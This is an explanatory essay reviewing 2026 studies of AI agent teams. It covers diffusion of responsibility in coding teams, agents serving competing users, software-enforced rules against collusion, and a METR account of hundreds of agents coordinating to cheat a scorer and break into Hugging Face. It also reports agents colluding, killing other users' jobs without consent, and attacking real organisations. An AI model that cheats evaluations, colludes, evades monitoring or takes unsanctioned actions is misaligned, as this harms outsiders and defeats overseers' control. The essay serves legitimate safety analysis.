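In another task, they built a program that picks 50 news articles out of 90. At most 5% of the picks could be misinformation, but the most popular articles mostly were misinformation, and the program also had to attract as many views as possible. (The official target for views was out of reach even for a program that ignored safety.)

In each team, a project manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmers, who could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model. Srinivasan and colleagues tried five models, with about 30 runs of each model in each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the sepsis programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about one point for Sonnet 4.6.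 On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict the gap on one task from the gap on another, or from how capable the model is.

### Who checked the whole program?

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. To look for it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run and record whether any agent

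- tested the complete program on real data,
- noticed that it was harming patients, for example by missing most sepsis cases, and
- tried to fix this, left it to another agent, or argued that it did not need fixing.

Sonnet had to support each finding with a quotation from the transcript. Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. This was the case even though a team was counted as having done one of these things if just one of its nine agents did it.

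Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points, so these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. On the news task they account for 16%, which could be due to chance.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the 84% is not a causal estimate, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. A run that begins cautiously may both test more and treat more patients. Sonnet also had each run's final score before it read the transcripts, which may have biased its labels.

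### Telling everyone and telling one

The remedies are better evidence, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned them at random. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the safety score above that of an ordinary team, in percentage points over all five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent does everything | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
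| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change anyone's code. The specification was a document about the safety of the whole system that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Together, the lead and the specification brought most teams close to or above the level of single agents. Each was less reliable alone, and the lead made almost no difference on the news task. The group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but did not reliably close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close it either, even when the reviewers were told to look for dangers to the whole system.

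The most informative failure came from the sepsis task. All eight programmers were told that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem they saw, whoever had caused it. This did not close the gap, but giving the responsibility to one programmer did for most models. If the members had simply cared too little about safety, telling all eight should have worked at least as well as telling one. Durkheim would have called this an effect of the division of labour, since the weights were the same and only the distribution of roles differed.

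But the safety lead's task covers the whole program, as a single agent's does, and that alone may be why the lead works well. To find out, a tester could give one agent a single module and tell it about eight colleagues that do not exist. If this agent also fails to check the whole program, the gap comes from how the model responds to a narrow assignment, and a developer could measure that response without running a team.

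Even then, training the narrowness away might be unwise. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assignment is often sensible, and that agents can cause harm by going beyond it on their own initiative. Naming a lead gives one agent a wider task and leaves the others unchanged, which is a good reason to prefer it to training, whatever explains the gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification worked differently, by making the programmers more cautious in their own modules. It did not make teams test more or notice more harm, and the three behaviours account for only 6% of its effect on the sepsis task. The best remedy therefore changed both how the group was organised and what its members aimed at.

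A similar pattern appeared in ten consulting tasks, which ranged from waste management at a car plant to predatory lending. Teams of 11 or 12 agents running on the older Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, judged by the principles Anthropic has published for Claude. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's. Most of the newer models had smaller gaps even without an ethics lead.

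### One agent for each user

The programmers at least had a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, while all the users drew on the same limited resource. They then compared these teams with a single agent that served everybody. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another, as a share of the best possible outcome:

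| What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | A remedy that helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | A team lead with no jobs of its own |
| A queue of code changes before a release | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | The same booking instructions for every agent |
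| A group order or booking | About twice the team's rate | | Software that makes an agent read its messages before paying |

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Having a lead direct the others improved the result at every team size. When Paliskara and colleagues also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. The initial failure looks like the one in the sepsis task, in that nobody had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

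At the clinic, agents had to make room for urgent patients by moving routine appointments. Instead, they often offered an urgent patient self-care advice, a place on the waiting list or an appointment on a later day. Opus 5 teams usually didn't fail for lack of information. When they missed a patient whose facts had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases. Messaging even hurt Opus 5 teams, which succeeded 69.5% of the time with it and 81.0% without it in the runs that allow a comparison.

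Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's 84.3% and 74.2%. The single agent might also have improved with these instructions. But the result shows that a team can fail mostly because of a habit all its members share, and that correcting the habit in each member can be enough.

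The personal assistants failed because of the timing of their messages. One user had asked for something specific, such as a side dish only, and the message had almost always gone to the agent that placed the order. In a third to a half of cases, however, the message had not yet entered that agent's context when the agent paid. Rerunning failed Opus 5 orders without changes succeeded 45.5% of the time. Allowing only a lead to pay made little difference (47.4%), although using a lead had worked for the computing budget. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

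Some differences came straight from the models. In the budget setting, agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times a run and Opus 5 agents never. The shared budget gave all of them the same opportunity, so it can't explain why only some took it. (Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgments against those of people.)

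The two kinds of remedy can overlap, as they did in the merge queue (the queue of code changes). Telling every Opus 5 agent the order of priority worked about as well as adding a lead. The instruction went to each agent individually, but it helped because they all had the same order of priority and could fit their actions to it.

### Rules that software enforces

Better instructions may not be enough when agents gain by ignoring them, as sellers do when they collude. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose to leave the agents as they are and change the consequences of what they do. Software outside the agents monitors their public behaviour and applies a published set of rules. An agent might be in good standing, under warning, fined or suspended, and the rules state what moves it from one condition to another and how it can return. (Pierucci also worked on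 *Agentic Microphysics*.)

The case for such rules rests on doubts about training. A capable model may have picked up goals that its developers did not intend, and it may hide them when it recognises a test. Agents that behave well alone may also slide into collusion after dealing with one another repeatedly. A penalty can work in both cases, provided that agents respond to incentives, and nobody has to know what is inside them. The same rules can therefore cover agents from companies that keep their weights secret. Pierucci and colleagues want compliance to pay "regardless of internal dispositions". For a seller, this requires

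*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from collusion,

where *p* is the probability that the software detects and penalises the collusion, and *S* is the expected size of the penalty. If colluding brings in an extra $100 and *p* is 0.4, for example, the penalty must be at least $250.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two AI-run firms sold the same two products in a simulated market. In every round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as the total supply rose. The firms could not communicate directly, but they could collude by each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its competitor. The experiment used six pairings of three models, with 90 runs for each kind of rule:

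| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written prohibition on firms colluding or dividing the market had no reliable effect. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it (3.60 against 2.93). Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings.

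It is less certain that the fines were responsible. Unlike firms under the written prohibition, firms under enforced rules also received a notice every round about their standing and how to improve it. The measure of success is also open to question, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues defined the level of collusion by concentration and specialisation, the same two quantities the software checked. A firm that learned to stay just below the software's limits would therefore appear to have reformed. Total profits did fall by 16%, but the fines themselves accounted for part of that.

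One objection is that such rules leave bad dispositions in place. The software warned or penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so the threat of a fine did not end the conduct. Nothing in the results suggests that the same agents would compete honestly without enforcement. Defenders can reply that societies also fine companies without first making them virtuous. But Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that human institutions also rely on conscience and concern for reputation, and that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. Without one, gaps in monitoring matter more, because an agent that is still disposed to seek the profit has a reason to collude where the software doesn't monitor, or to interfere with the software.

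Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest also using the rulings to train the agents. That could improve their dispositions, but it could also teach them what the software doesn't detect.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of agents tried to interfere with the system that judged them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software weaknesses, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. A mistake in the test made some agents' tasks impossible to complete in the intended way, and many of these agents started looking for ways to cheat. Within days, hundreds of agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

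METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened up to 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a member of the safety group Redwood Research to study more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up what became the main message board. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours, and roughly 1,200 had used it by 13 July. They first asked questions and shared ideas, then organised projects in which dozens or hundreds of agents looked for a way to cheat that would work for all of them. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the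 coordinator. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Their main motive was to understand the automatic scorer. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped data held by Hugging Face would help them get round this check, which OpenAI had not in fact implemented. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the research would be useful to many agents and were inclined to help others on the board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary of the report that some agents wanted solutions to their own tasks or access to shared resources, and that agents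 rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

These findings about motives need some caution. The investigators had so many long transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

### What each account of the break-in explains

A group-level account explains why the attack happened when it did and became so large. After one agent posted a way into Hugging Face and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds of agents left other projects to join. The group also achieved things that METR thinks a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their computing allowance left and pressed them to volunteer.

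Some of what developed on the board fits Durkheim's definition of a social fact. Agents called any agent that had seen an answer obtained by cheating "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would disqualify it. They warned newcomers not to look at such answers, and recruiters argued that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose. The label outlasted the agents that first used it and affected what later arrivals did, although the check they feared did not exist. The main board's founder mattered less. Another agent had started a different board about five hours earlier, so the agents would probably have found some way to communicate without that founder.

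The group's history does not explain why an agent that was still alone would try to cheat when given an impossible task, or why so many agents would join an attack they had recognised as wrong. Those are facts about the model and its training. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model, which the company describes as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 5% of the activity, but we cannot conclude that it was less willing to attack without knowing what share of the agents ran on it.

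The 90% figure is also ambiguous. The board may have persuaded nearly everyone on it, or agents inclined to cheat may have been more likely to end up there. The 533 agents had already found the board and stayed for hours, while most of the agents in the test never used it. A researcher could separate influence from selection by giving copies of the main model the same task, with and without messages from the board. But METR could not run the model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The figures also don't show whether the attack had a tipping point, as the groups that switched from one opinion to another did.

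A single agent can attack outsiders without help. When the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes attempts to put malicious code into an open-source project and to pressure its maintainer through fake identities. These attempts need no social explanation because the model was acting alone.

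In the Hugging Face incident, different remedies would have prevented different parts of the failure. Effective isolation would have stopped the collective projects, but agents with impossible tasks would still have tried to cheat on their own. Removing the impossible tasks would have removed most of the pressure to cheat without changing how the model behaves under pressure. If the agents had known how OpenAI really scored the test, they could have submitted the answers they already had and would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. That would have prevented the break-in, but the cheating would have succeeded.
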